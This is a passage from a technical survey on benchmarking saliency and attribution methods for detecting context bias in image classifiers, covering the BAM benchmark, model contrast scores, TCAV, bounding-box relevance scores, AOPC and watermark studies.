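The leakage score conflicts with the aim of detecting context bias. Sakib and colleagues treat sensitivity outside the object as a fault of the map, but if the network is biased, the map may be right to show it. Suppose a network labels an object mostly by its background. Covering the most important part of the object might lower the probability by 20%, and covering the most important part of the background might lower it by 60%. An accurate map would identify these pixels and receive a leakage score of 3. A map that ranked an irrelevant patch of background highest would receive a better score,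 close to 0, because covering that patch changes nothing.

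## Objects pasted into scenes: varying how informative a cue is

Hoyer and colleagues added their textures at only two strengths. In *BIM*, Yang and Kim (2019) varied the cue's strength in ten steps, from an object that identifies a single class to one that appears in every class and so provides no information about the class. They later renamed the benchmark BAM (Benchmarking Attribution Methods), the name other researchers use when citing it.

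BAM swaps the usual roles of object and background. The classes are scenes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, and the planted cue is an object pasted into the scene. A scene classifier that relies on a pasted dog has a context bias, just like a network that recognises a digit by the texture behind it.

### One set of images, two classifiers

Yang and Kim cut objects out of MS COCO photographs, using the dataset's own outlines, and pasted them into scene photographs from MiniPlaces. They made 100,000 images from ten object classes and ten scene classes. Each object is between a third and half the size of the scene and is placed at a random position. Some of the images look odd, but Yang and Kim consider this harmless because the object only has to mark out a known region of the image.

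Every image has an object label and a scene label. Yang and Kim trained one network on the object labels and another on the scene labels, using the same images. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so neither label helps predict the other. The pixels that one network needs for its task are therefore no help to the other.

To find out whether the networks had learned to ignore them, Yang and Kim removed one part of the image at a time. They either replaced the scene with plain grey or used the original scene without the pasted object.

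| Test images | Accuracy of the object classifier | Accuracy of the scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object on scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 93.6% |

With ten classes, guessing yields 10%. Each classifier's accuracy therefore falls to about chance without the relevant part of the image and barely changes without the irrelevant part. Each also keeps more than 98% of its correct answers when the irrelevant part is removed. As a finer check, Yang and Kim compared the network's outputs before and after this removal using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The median divergence was below one ten-millionth when both predictions were correct and at least 1.0 when one was wrong.

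This is a stricter behavioural check than Hoyer and colleagues' loss of segmentation quality, because it shows both that the scene classifier needs the scene and that it does not need the object. However, all the networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects, so the scene classifier may still respond to a dog in ways that do not change its prediction.

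### From a dog in one class to a dog in all ten

The object classifier and the scene classifier are extreme cases, since the first relies entirely on the object and the second ignores it. A biased network normally uses the cue together with the features that define the class. To create such networks, Yang and Kim trained ten more scene classifiers and varied the share of scene classes that contain a dog, which they call the commonality $k$.

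At $k = 0.1$, every bamboo forest in the training data has a dog in it. In the notes to the published code, PyPI's *BAM* (PyPI is a public store of Python packages), Yang and Kim explain that the other nine classes then have no pasted object at all. At $k = 0.2$ a second class also has dogs, and so on up to $k = 1.0$, where all ten have them. If the ten classes are equally common, the dog's value as a clue follows directly:

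$$\Pr[\text{bamboo forest}\mid\text{dog}] = \frac{1}{10k}$$

At $k = 0.1$, the dog alone identifies the scene. At $k = 1.0$, guessing the scene from the dog succeeds 10% of the time, the same as guessing without looking at the image, so the network trained on these images serves as the reference. It is a better reference than a network trained on scenes alone because it has seen pasted dogs throughout its training. If a biased network's saliency map highlights the dog and the reference network's map doesn't, the difference cannot arise merely because one of them is unfamiliar with pasted dogs.

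Yang and Kim then tested each network on bamboo forests with and without the dog. The table shows the two ends of the series and the point at which the result changes:

| Commonality $k$ | Chance that an image with a dog shows a bamboo forest | Accuracy with the dog | Accuracy without the dog | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 97% | 78% | 19 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 98% | 77% | 21 |
| 0.6 | 17% | 95% | 81% | 14 |
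| 0.7 | 14% | 92% | 93% | −1 |
| 1.0 | 10% | 95% | 93% | 2 |

For $k$ between 0.2 and 0.6, the accuracy loss is also between 14 and 21 points, and at 0.8 and 0.9 it is again close to zero. The dog's importance broadly declines as $k$ rises, as Yang and Kim intended, but the decline happens mostly in one step. The loss does not shrink between 0.1 and 0.2, although the dog's value as a clue halves, and it drops to about zero between 0.6 and 0.7, where the dog's value barely changes.

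A plausible explanation for the flat stretch at the start is that removing the dog tests how the network treats its absence. Below $k = 1.0$, every bamboo forest in the training data has a dog, so a missing dog is equally strong evidence against "bamboo forest" at 0.1 and at 0.9. By that reasoning, the loss should persist up to 0.9, but it doesn't.

The networks from $k = 0.7$ upwards may never have learned to use the dog for this class. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), which also tests saliency methods with planted features, warns that this can happen when the original features suffice. The scene evidently suffices for most bamboo forests, since even the network at $k = 0.1$ recognises 78% of them without the dog. Alternatively, the dog may still raise the score for "bamboo forest" in these networks, but too little to change the prediction. Yang and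 Kim trained only one network for each value of $k$, so the exact position of the step may also be due to chance in training.

Adding dogs to other scenes, as in Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score, would help decide between these explanations. It would show whether adding a dog to a bedroom makes the network classify it as "bamboo forest", and whether this effect declines gradually with $k$ even though the effect of removing the dog does not.

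### Subtracting one network's map from another's

Yang and Kim's main score compares how much saliency the same object receives from two networks. Let $M(f,x)$ be the saliency map for network $f$ and image $x$, and let $I$ be 1 on the object's pixels and 0 elsewhere. The average saliency of the object in one image is

$$g(f,x)=\frac{\sum_i I_i\,M_i(f,x)}{\sum_i I_i}$$

This resembles the context bias detection score of Hoyer and colleagues, except that it averages over the cue alone instead of the whole context. $G(f)$ is the mean of $g$ over all images that the network classifies correctly. The model contrast score, MCS, is the difference between two networks:

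$$\text{MCS}=G(f_1)-G(f_2)$$

In the absolute version, $f_1$ is the object classifier and $f_2$ is the scene classifier. In the relative version, $f_1$ is a scene classifier trained at a lower value of $k$, and $f_2$ is the one trained at $k = 1.0$. A higher score is better in both versions.

Suppose a dog covers only four pixels. The map for the object classifier gives them 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, an average of 0.6. The map for the scene classifier gives them 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, an average of 0.1. If all images are like this one, MCS is $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$. Now suppose another method draws the dog's outline whatever the network computes, and its averages are 0.60 and 0.55. Its MCS is only 0.05, even though its map for the object classifier highlights the dog just as strongly.

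Because of the subtraction, a method scores well only if it marks the object more for the network that needs it than for the network that does not. A simpler test would check only that the scene classifier's map leaves a dog in the image unmarked, but a method that assigned zero to every pixel of every image would pass. Under MCS that method gets $0 - 0 = 0$, the same score as a method that marks everything.

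Subtraction does not make different methods comparable, though, because a method that multiplied all its values by ten would raise its MCS tenfold without improving its maps. Yang and Kim therefore average each map over the colour channels, cap its values at the 99th percentile and rescale it to the range from 0 to 1. They count only positive values in the scores because they are interested in pixels that a method wrongly marks as evidence for the prediction.

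Rescaling each map separately discards its overall strength, so MCS reflects only how the dog compares with the brightest part of the same map. This can hide a difference between the networks. Suppose that, before rescaling, the dog and the brightest part of the background both have a value of 5 in one network and 0.05 in the other. Slight changes to the dog affect the first network a hundred times as much, yet after rescaling the dog has a value of 1 in both maps and MCS is zero. Rescaling can also create a difference where the dog's raw saliency is the same. If the dog has a value of 2 in both networks, but the brightest background pixel has 2 in one and 8 in the other, the dog's rescaled values are 1 and 0.25, and MCS is 0.75.

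MCS also ignores everything outside the object. A method that turned the entire image white for one network and black for the other would get the maximum score of 1. MCS therefore measures detection and cannot replace a localisation score such as CBL, which would show that such a method fails to localise.

### Which methods followed the change

Yang and Kim compared Grad-CAM, the vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. They also included Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which produces a single number rather than a saliency map. The number measures how a concept such as "dog" affects a network's predictions of a class.

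To compute it, one first needs example images with and without the concept. Yang and Kim used 100 images with a dog and 100 scenes without one. A linear classifier learns to separate the network's internal activations for the two groups, and the direction perpendicular to its dividing plane, $v$, represents the concept. If $a(x)$ is the activation of the chosen layer and $h_c$ the part of the network that turns it into a score for class $c$, the sensitivity to the concept is

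$$\nabla h_c\big(a(x)\big)^\top v$$

A positive value means that a small step in the "dog" direction raises the class score. The TCAV score is the share of images for which the value is positive. Yang and Kim computed it at several layers, dropped the layers that failed a significance test and averaged the scores from the rest.

Grad-CAM and TCAV had clearly the highest absolute MCS over 10,000 images, and the ranking held when Yang and Kim changed the size and position of the objects. Most of the other maps, judged by eye, also changed in the right direction between the object classifier and the scene classifier, but by much less. Yang and Kim found it hard to rank the methods from pictures alone.

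Across the series of scene classifiers, TCAV's relative MCS had the highest correlation with the loss of accuracy without the dog, closely followed by Grad-CAM's. The other methods varied much less. Guided backpropagation hardly changed, and the edges of the dog remained visible in its maps for every value of $k$. This is the worst behaviour in the comparison for someone looking for context bias, because it produces false alarms.

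The correlations are weaker evidence than ten values of $k$ might suggest. The loss of accuracy is nearly a step, so a method could correlate almost perfectly with it by giving one high value up to $k = 0.6$ and one low value from 0.7 on. The test is useful for checking whether a method separates networks that use the dog from networks that do not, but it provides little evidence of whether the method can rank the first six networks by how much they use it. A method whose contrast fell smoothly as the dog became less informative would even score lower.

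### Why a high rank for TCAV does not rule out false alarms

The TCAV score counts how many sensitivities are positive and disregards their size. If a dog raises the class score by a negligible amount in every image, the TCAV score is 1. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this problem using noisy pictures of red or green bars, either horizontal or vertical. They trained a small network to recognise the bars' orientation, which was independent of their colour, and it reached 100% accuracy on test images. Colour was still significant under TCAV in two of the three layers, even though the sensitivities to colour were smaller than those to orientation. The activations contained colour information, which was enough to produce a direction along which the sensitivities had a consistent sign.

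Research on BAM's images supports the same conclusion. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) pastes objects into MiniPlaces scenes, as Yang and Kim did, and estimates how much an object's presence causes the classifier's output to change. TCAV tends to overstate the object's importance relative to this estimate when the object is strongly correlated with the label, as it is at low values of $k$. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that correlated concepts can make TCAV misleading in standard networks, because a direction meant to represent the dog may partly represent whatever usually appears with dogs.

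This is consistent with TCAV's high MCS, because the subtraction removes any overestimate that both networks share. If the true values were 0.6 and 0 and TCAV returned 0.9 and 0.3, its MCS would be the correct 0.6, but the second network's score of 0.3 would still be a false alarm. The chance level is also unusual, since the difference between the two classifiers was −0.3 instead of zero when Yang and Kim replaced the dog direction with random ones.

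Schrouff and colleagues proposed a replacement that draws on integrated gradients. It accumulates the sensitivity along a path from a baseline to the image's activation and multiplies it by how far the activation moves in the concept's direction, so small effects remain small. They tested it on BAM with two architectures and a stricter version of MCS, which subtracts the highest score the concept gets for any class in the network that should ignore it. Using more example images to learn the concept improved the contrast for their method, but not consistently for the original TCAV.

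### A larger set of images and the problem of scale

BAM's ten objects and ten scenes are a narrow basis for ranking methods. In *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) extended it to 53 object classes and 100 scene classes, with more than 2.6 million training images. They kept only cut-outs that an object detector recognised with at least 50% confidence, which excluded fragments too small to identify. They also discarded scenes in which the detector found an object before they had pasted one, because such a scene might contain, for example, a real dog that the object mask leaves out.

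Their figures for ResNet50, the architecture that Yang and Kim had used, show where the differences in MCS come from. The last column is the object's saliency in the object classifier divided by that in the scene classifier:

| Method | Object classifier | Scene classifier | Difference (MCS) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.090 | 0.019 | 0.07 | 4.7 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.02 | 1.9 |
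| Integrated gradients | 0.076 | 0.029 | 0.05 | 2.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.754 | 0.261 | 0.49 | 2.9 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0.293 | 0.025 | 0.27 | 11.7 |

The method in the last row sends a signal back through the network's positive connections and subtracts the corresponding map for "not this class". Grad-CAM has by far the largest difference, but by ratio it falls behind the vanilla gradient. When the object becomes irrelevant, its value drops to about a third under Grad-CAM and to about a fifth under the vanilla gradient.

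Rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 did not solve the problem of scale. A gradient map has a few bright specks among many dark pixels, so its average over an object is low even when the specks are in the right place. Grad-CAM produces a smooth blob with high values over a wide area. Li and colleagues call comparing these averages unfair and propose comparing the share of each map's total saliency that falls on the object. On this measure, Grad-CAM came last of the five methods on ResNet50, scoring 0.205 against 0.310 for the vanilla gradient. Grad-CAM's grid on ResNet50 has only 7 by 7 cells, so the blob spills over the object's edges. On VGG16, where the grid is finer, it scored 0.693 and came second to contrastive excitation backpropagation.

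The ratio also has a weakness, because it is very high for any method whose values for the scene classifier are close to zero. But the disagreement between the two measures matters for the ranking in the original experiment, because Grad-CAM's lead in absolute MCS is partly due to its larger values. Its high correlation with the loss of accuracy is better evidence, since multiplying all the values by a positive constant does not change a correlation.

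Guided backpropagation's results also depended on the architecture. On VGG16, the object's average saliency was 0.060 for the object classifier and 0.009 for the scene classifier, a larger relative drop than the vanilla gradient's. There is good evidence that guided backpropagation's maps hardly respond to what the network uses on ResNet50, which both groups tested, but this may not hold for every network.

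For a user with a single network, the absolute values in the table are more troubling than the rankings. Grad-CAM gives the object 0.261 in a scene classifier that doesn't use it, while the vanilla gradient gives it only 0.090 in an object classifier that depends on it entirely. No single threshold could therefore work for both methods.

### Comparing images instead of networks

Yang and Kim supplement MCS with two scores that need only one network. For the input dependence rate, they show the scene classifier the same scene with and without a pasted object, $x^{+}$ and $x$. The object is useless to this classifier and covers part of a scene that it can use. The saliency of the region should therefore fall when the object is there, and the score is the share of images in which it does:

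$$\text{IDR}=\Pr\big[g(f_s,x^{+})<g(f_s,x)\big]$$

Random maps would get 50%. Grad-CAM and the vanilla gradient did best. Li and colleagues also found the vanilla gradient best. They report instead the share of images in which the region's saliency rises when the object is added, which for the vanilla gradient was below 1% on both architectures.

The input independence rate uses a network trained on scenes without objects. Starting from a picture of a dog, Yang and Kim search for a patch $\delta$ that is clearly visible but leaves the network's output almost unchanged. Apart from terms that keep the pixel values valid and the patch in its place, they minimise

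$$\lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert^2-\eta\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises any change in the class scores, and the second rewards a strong patch. The resulting patch still looks like a dog. Because it hardly changes the class scores, Yang and Kim expect the saliency of the region it covers to stay about the same. The score is the share of images in which that saliency changes by less than 10%. All the saliency methods except Grad-CAM and the vanilla gradient failed on more than 80% of the 100 images tested, and the guided backpropagation maps again showed a conspicuous dog.

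The vanilla gradient does well on these two scores but poorly on MCS, because MCS depends on the size of a change and the gradient's averages are small to begin with. The input dependence rate depends only on the direction of a change, so a fall from 0.020 to 0.019 counts as much as a fall from 0.9 to 0.1. Training also improves the gradient's input dependence rate. As Yang and Kim explain, a network that learns to disregard an object becomes insensitive to small changes in it, and the gradient measures this sensitivity.

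The way the patch is made explains the result for the input independence rate. The search changes the image in directions that hardly affect the output, so Yang and Kim expect the gradient to stay much the same. Integrated gradients and gradient × input multiply by the pixel values, which the patch changes a lot. Yang and Kim take the result as a reason to question this multiplication.

However, a method can fail the test without being wrong. Suppose a network's class score is $x_1 - x_2$ and the patch adds 0.5 to both pixels. The score and the gradient stay the same. Gradient × input assigns an additional 0.5 to the first pixel and −0.5 to the second, which correctly describes two effects that cancel. Yang and Kim count only the positive values, so the patch appears to have gained importance, and the method fails. They search for patches whose total effect is close to zero, which can include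 patches with strong opposing effects as well as patches with no effect. *XAI-Units* (2025), a later benchmark, covers cancellation among other behaviours and pairs its datasets with models whose internal mechanisms are known, so that evaluators can work out in advance what scores a method should give.

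## A ball beside every cat and apples on apple trees: small and diffuse cues

Yang and Kim pasted large objects into scenes. A cue in real photographs can be much smaller, or can spread over the whole background without a clear outline. Schaaf and colleagues (2021) tried one cue of each kind in *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification*. They put a ball beside every cat in one dataset and apple trees behind the apples in another, and measured whether saliency shifted from the object to the cue.

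### Two cues and eight networks

The first dataset contains photographs of cats and dogs. Every cat in the biased version appears with a ball, while the unbiased version leaves the balls out. The second dataset has five classes: apples, bananas, corn, peaches and pineapples. In the biased version, a network can identify apples from the apple trees in the background, which it can't do in the unbiased version.

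Schaaf and colleagues trained two architectures, EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV1, on all four sets of images, which makes eight networks. All of them started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and the early layers stayed fixed during training. Each network then classified both versions of its dataset, with these accuracies:

| Test images | EfficientNet, biased | EfficientNet, reference | MobileNet, biased | MobileNet, reference |
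|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats with a ball, and dogs | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Cats without a ball, and dogs | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Fruit, biased version | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Fruit, unbiased version | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

The biased networks lost 17 to 25 points without the cue, so they had clearly learned it, but they did not all rely on it equally. If there are as many cats as dogs and the missing ball affects only the cats, the biased EfficientNet still recognised about half of the cats. It must have learned something about cats too, so a map that marked only the ball would be wrong for some pictures. The fruit networks seem to have depended almost completely on the background. They lost 20 or 21 points, as expected if apples make up a fifth of the test images and the networks missed nearly all of them.

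This behavioural check has two gaps. None of the test images shows a dog with a ball, so we do not know whether adding a ball would change the prediction from "dog" to "cat". The background also affects the reference EfficientNet for fruit, whose accuracy was 8 points lower on the biased version, so its maps are an imperfect baseline. If apples account for the whole difference, its accuracy on apples was 40 points lower.

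### Two ways to measure how much saliency an object gets

Schaaf and colleagues had boxes marking the position of each cat, dog, ball and fruit. To measure how far a saliency map agrees with a box, they used two scores from Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. "Relevance" in the names of these scores is another word for saliency. If $B$ is the set of pixels in the box and $M_i \ge 0$ the saliency of pixel $i$, the relevance mass accuracy is the share of all saliency that falls in the box:

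$$\text{RMA}=\frac{\sum_{i\in B}M_i}{\sum_i M_i}$$

For the relevance rank accuracy, one takes as many top-ranked pixels as the box contains and counts how many of them lie inside it. If $T$ is the set of the $|B|$ pixels with the highest saliency,

$$\text{RRA}=\frac{|T\cap B|}{|B|}$$

The two can disagree sharply. Suppose an image has 12 pixels and a ball covers four of them:

| | Saliency on the ball | Saliency elsewhere | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
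|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 and five zeros | 8/10 = 0.80 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Map B | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 on each of eight pixels | 4/10 = 0.40 | 4/4 = 1.00 |

Map A concentrates on one spot of the ball, which gives it a high mass accuracy, but its three next-brightest pixels lie elsewhere. Map B is nearly uniform, yet its rank accuracy is perfect because the ball is slightly brighter than everything else. Arras and colleagues did not intend either score to require saliency across the whole object. Mass accuracy doesn't require it, but rank accuracy reaches 1 only if every pixel in the box ranks above every pixel outside it.

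Both scores also depend on the size of the box. On average, a map of random values gets a score equal to the share of the image that the box covers, which is 0.33 in the example. Even a random map therefore tends to give a high score for a cat that fills most of the picture and a low score for a ball. Schaaf and colleagues enlarged the boxes of the balls and fruits by 50% because these objects are small and some methods produce blurry maps.

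Arras and colleagues designed the scores for computer-generated scenes with a plain background, where they could assume that the relevant pixels lay on the objects. They warned against assuming this for ordinary photographs, in which a network may use the context. Schaaf and colleagues do not need this assumption, because they compare how much saliency the same object receives in the biased network and in the reference network.

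### From the cat to the ball

They compared Grad-CAM, integrated gradients with a black baseline, and two methods that have not come up so far. Score-CAM combines a network's feature maps as Grad-CAM does, but takes their weights from class scores instead of gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and passes it back through the network, layer by layer. Each unit $j$ divides its share $R_j$ among the units $i$ below it in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$, the activation of $i$ times the weight of its connection to $j$:

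$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}+\epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}\big)}\,R_j$$

If two units contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with a share of 8, they receive 6 and 2 when $\epsilon$ is zero. A positive $\epsilon$ keeps the formula stable when contributions nearly cancel, but loses part of the score. Schaaf and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 10.

All four cat-and-dog networks received the images in which the cats have balls. For the cats, the average mass accuracies were as follows, across architectures and methods:

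| Box | Reference networks | Biased networks |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Ball | about 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.8 |

As a user would hope, all four methods responded to the bias and put much of the saliency on the ball, while the values for dogs hardly changed. The shift was larger for EfficientNet, which had also lost more accuracy without the ball, so Schaaf and colleagues conclude that MobileNet was less biased. That comparison is only suggestive because it uses one pair of networks per architecture.

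Rank accuracy also rose for the ball, but it fell only slightly for the cat. Schaaf and colleagues suspect the drop was small because the cat boxes are large, so many high-ranking pixels fall inside them by chance.

They scored maps only for correctly classified images. For the biased networks, this excludes almost none of the pictures with the ball, because they classified 97% to 99% of those correctly. But it also excludes a biased network's mistakes on cats without a ball, which a user would most want explained.

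### Away from the apples, towards the trees

The background trees had no bounding box, so Schaaf and colleagues measured how much saliency remained on the apples. For EfficientNet, mass accuracy on apples was about 50 points lower in the biased network than in the reference network, and rank accuracy was about 30 points lower. MobileNet's values varied more between classes, but its accuracy also fell clearly more for apples than for any other fruit.

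For a diffuse cue, this detects the bias without locating it. When saliency moves off the apple and onto the background, the score is the same whether it lands on leaves or sky. The score would also fall if the map turned into noise. But the maps for the other four fruits in the same networks did not collapse, so general deterioration is an unlikely explanation.

Among the four methods, Grad-CAM had high mass accuracy and comparatively poor rank accuracy, and Score-CAM had the reverse, much as in the example with the ball. Schaaf and colleagues infer that the highest values of these methods do not necessarily lie where most of the saliency is. But Map A has its highest value inside the box and still gets a low rank accuracy, so Grad-CAM may just be concentrating on part of the object. Integrated gradients and LRP were the most stable methods and usually scored highest on both measures for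 the fruits.

The mass accuracies of Grad-CAM and Score-CAM are not strictly comparable with the others in this ranking, because the saliency maps were processed differently. Integrated gradients and LRP return three values per pixel, one for each colour channel, and Schaaf and colleagues combined them by adding their squares. Squaring gives more weight to the pixels with the highest saliency. If the object has a saliency of 3 and the background 1, the object's share is 75% before squaring and 90% after it. Grad-CAM and Score-CAM return one value per pixel, so they don't need this step.

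### Plausible maps of dogs

Schaaf and colleagues added a third measure, which tests whether the marked pixels matter to the network. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) replace the highest-ranked region of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, then the next, and so on for 100 steps. In their tests, this changed 15.7% of the image. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps out of $L$, the area over the perturbation curve, averaged over all test images, is

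$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\big)$$

If a class score of 0.9 drops to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 in three steps, the differences from 0.9 are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and AOPC is $1.8/4 = 0.45$. A map that ranks the important regions first makes the score fall early, so its AOPC is high. Perturbing regions in random order provides a baseline.

In each cell below, the first number is for cats and the second for dogs:

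| Network | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | Integrated gradients | LRP | Random order, both classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet, biased | 0.12 / 0.01 | 0.11 / 0.01 | 0.72 / 0.00 | 0.67 / 0.00 | 0.04 |
| MobileNet, biased | 0.07 / 0.14 | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.35 / 0.15 | 0.29 / 0.14 | 0.10 |
| EfficientNet, reference | 0.02 / 0.35 | 0.00 / 0.36 | 0.04 / 0.18 | 0.05 / 0.20 | 0.04 |
| MobileNet, reference | 0.03 / 0.39 | 0.02 / 0.34 | 0.02 / 0.50 | 0.02 / 0.50 | 0.17 |

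Scrambling the pixels marked by the biased EfficientNet's saliency maps for dogs had almost no effect on the prediction, even though the maps had looked sound, with most of the saliency on the dog. Schaaf and colleagues suggest that the network relies almost entirely on the ball and classifies everything without one as a dog. If so, scrambling a dog's face would not change the prediction, because there would still be no ball beside the dog.

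The planted bias cannot be the whole explanation, because the reference networks show the same imbalance in reverse. Their predictions depended on the marked pixels for dogs but not for cats. A network with two classes needs to recognise only one of them and can assign the other by default. The random patches may also push the networks towards one class, and the single random baseline per network cannot rule this out. If random perturbation did not change the reference MobileNet's score for cats, an average change of 0.17 over equal numbers of cats and dogs would mean a change of 0.34 for dogs, the same as with Score-CAM.

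Schaaf and colleagues regard the dog maps as misleading and advise against relying on one measure. The measures, however, assess different properties of a map. Mass accuracy, like Hoyer and colleagues' CBL, does not depend on how much saliency a map contains. The dog may well be the most influential thing in the picture even though nothing in the picture has much influence, but a user who sees only the heatmap is still misled. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such conflicts arise because "faithful" does not specify what an explanation claims about the network or which comparisons would test that claim. They argue that the explanation's intended use must justify these choices. To find context bias, a user needs to know where the influence lies and how large it is.

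If a network labels a picture "dog" because it has no ball, no map of that picture can mark the missing ball. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) propose computing the map for a class on images of other classes. Here, that means computing the map for "dog" on a picture of a cat with a ball. The ball lowers the score for "dog", so it should get a negative value. Hesse and colleagues caution that noise can also produce negative values, so these do not prove that the network uses an absence. The approach needs maps with signed values, so it cannot use the squared maps of integrated gradients and LRP.

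AOPC is even harder to interpret for fruit. In the biased networks, it was 0.01 to 0.07 for apples and 0.47 to 0.59 for the other fruits. In the reference networks, it was 0.49 to 0.85 for apples. Schaaf and colleagues interpret the low values for apples as evidence that the maps detected the diffuse cue, because scrambling small patches leaves most of the trees intact. But a useless map would also get a low value, so the result is weak evidence about the quality of the maps. It does support the conclusion that the networks used the background, which the accuracies had already established.

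They also point out that the marked regions of the apple pictures did worse than regions in random order, which scored 0.13. But 0.13 is an average over all five fruits. If random perturbation doesn't change the score for apples and lowers it by 0.16 for each of the other four fruits, the average drop is still 0.13.

More generally, AOPC depends on the network as well as the map, so a difference in AOPC between a biased and a reference network does not show that one has the better map. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two linear models of four features, each of which outputs 1 when all the features are present. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. Removing the features in the correct order of importance lowers the output by an average of 0.75 in the first model and 0.90 in the second.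 Both rankings are perfect, but the first model scores lower because its output depends on more features, as it does in a network that uses a whole background. Edin and colleagues rescale each AOPC value using the lowest and highest values that any ranking could achieve for that model and input. In their tests on language models, this changed which models appeared to have the more faithful maps.

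### Many images, one pair of networks

Schaaf and colleagues used Welch's t-test, which compares the averages of two groups, to test whether the shifts in mass and rank accuracy could be due to chance. For the ball, every p-value was 0.00 to two decimals, and for apples 15 of 16 were below 0.05. The test treats each image as an independent observation, and there were 288 images of cats and dogs and 810 of fruit. It can show that two particular networks produce different maps on average. But with only one network per condition, it cannot show that the bias caused the difference, because two networks trained on the same data from different random starts might also differ. Ruling that out would take several networks per condition.

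The classes without a planted cue suggest that this problem is real. Dogs shifted significantly in 5 of 16 tests. For the four fruits other than apples, the p-value was 0.05 or less in 25 of 64 tests, where chance alone would produce about three:

| Method | Significant shifts in fruits without a planted cue |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 11 of 16 |
| Score-CAM | 10 of 16 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 of 16 |
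| LRP | 1 of 16 |

Schaaf and colleagues suggest that the bias may have affected the other classes too. This is plausible, since the absence of a tree is evidence for the other fruits, just as the absence of the texture was for the other digits. But ordinary variation between two training runs would look the same. A user who flagged every class with a significant shift in Grad-CAM would flag most of the fruits, and only the size of the shift would distinguish the apples. That size, and the fact that the shift has the same direction in both architectures and for both cues, are much better evidence than the p-values.

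### Watermarks on all or half of the cats

The ball appeared beside every cat, but only half the cats used to train one of Google PAIR's networks had watermarks. To compare this network's saliency maps with those of their other networks, Google PAIR used a simple measure related to rank accuracy. They squared the gradient, took the 0.5% of pixels with the highest values and calculated the share that fell inside the smallest rectangle around the watermark. They chose so few pixels because most gradient values are close to zero.

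For the network trained with watermarks on half the cats, the result depended on the kind of mistake. When the network mistook watermarked dogs for cats, most of the brightest pixels were in the rectangle. This was not the case for the mistakes discussed earlier, where it mistook cats without a watermark for dogs.

Part of this difference follows from the training data. If cats and dogs are equally common and all the cats have watermarks, a missing watermark proves that the animal is a dog. If only half the cats have them, 100 dogs and 50 cats out of every 200 animals lack a watermark, so an animal without one is only twice as likely to be a dog as a cat. A watermark proves that the animal is a cat in both cases. A network that learned these frequencies would rely much less on an empty corner when half the cats had watermarks, and an accurate map would mark the corner less.

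The other part is that it is hard to mark something that is absent from the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by a coloured patch and then mistook sheep without the patch for cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM marked mainly the sheep. Another technique, which finds the training images that most influenced a prediction, identified an image of a sheep with the patch.

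Perturbation methods can miss small cues too. Google PAIR covered one square of the picture at a time and recorded the change in the prediction. Covering the watermark in the corner with a large square changed the prediction from "cat" to "dog". When the squares were small, the method no longer highlighted the corner, because each square left part of the watermark visible.

Averaging many saliency maps may still reveal a faint bias. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, put watermarks in a random corner of zebra pictures and trained networks to separate zebras from horses. They divided each picture into named parts and averaged the saliency of each part over all pictures. In one table, the watermark averaged 0.0135, against 0.0051 for the mane and 0.0013 for the hooves. They report that these averages can reveal a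 network's reliance on a watermark even when accuracy hardly changes.

### Watermarks that stand out in every network

Averaging saliency maps cannot correct an error that all the maps share, and watermarks have sharp edges. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether sharp edges alone explain why watermarks stand out in the maps. They used 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs, some with a translucent watermark. In the biased data, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark. In one reference condition, half of each class had it, and in the other, none did. They trained 25 networks for each condition, using five random starts on each of five divisions of the data.

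The biased networks had learned to use the watermark. Clark and colleagues measured how often the networks ranked a random picture of one class above a random picture of the other, where guessing would score 50%. The biased networks scored 92% on biased test images but 79% when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Networks trained with evenly distributed watermarks scored 89% on both test sets.

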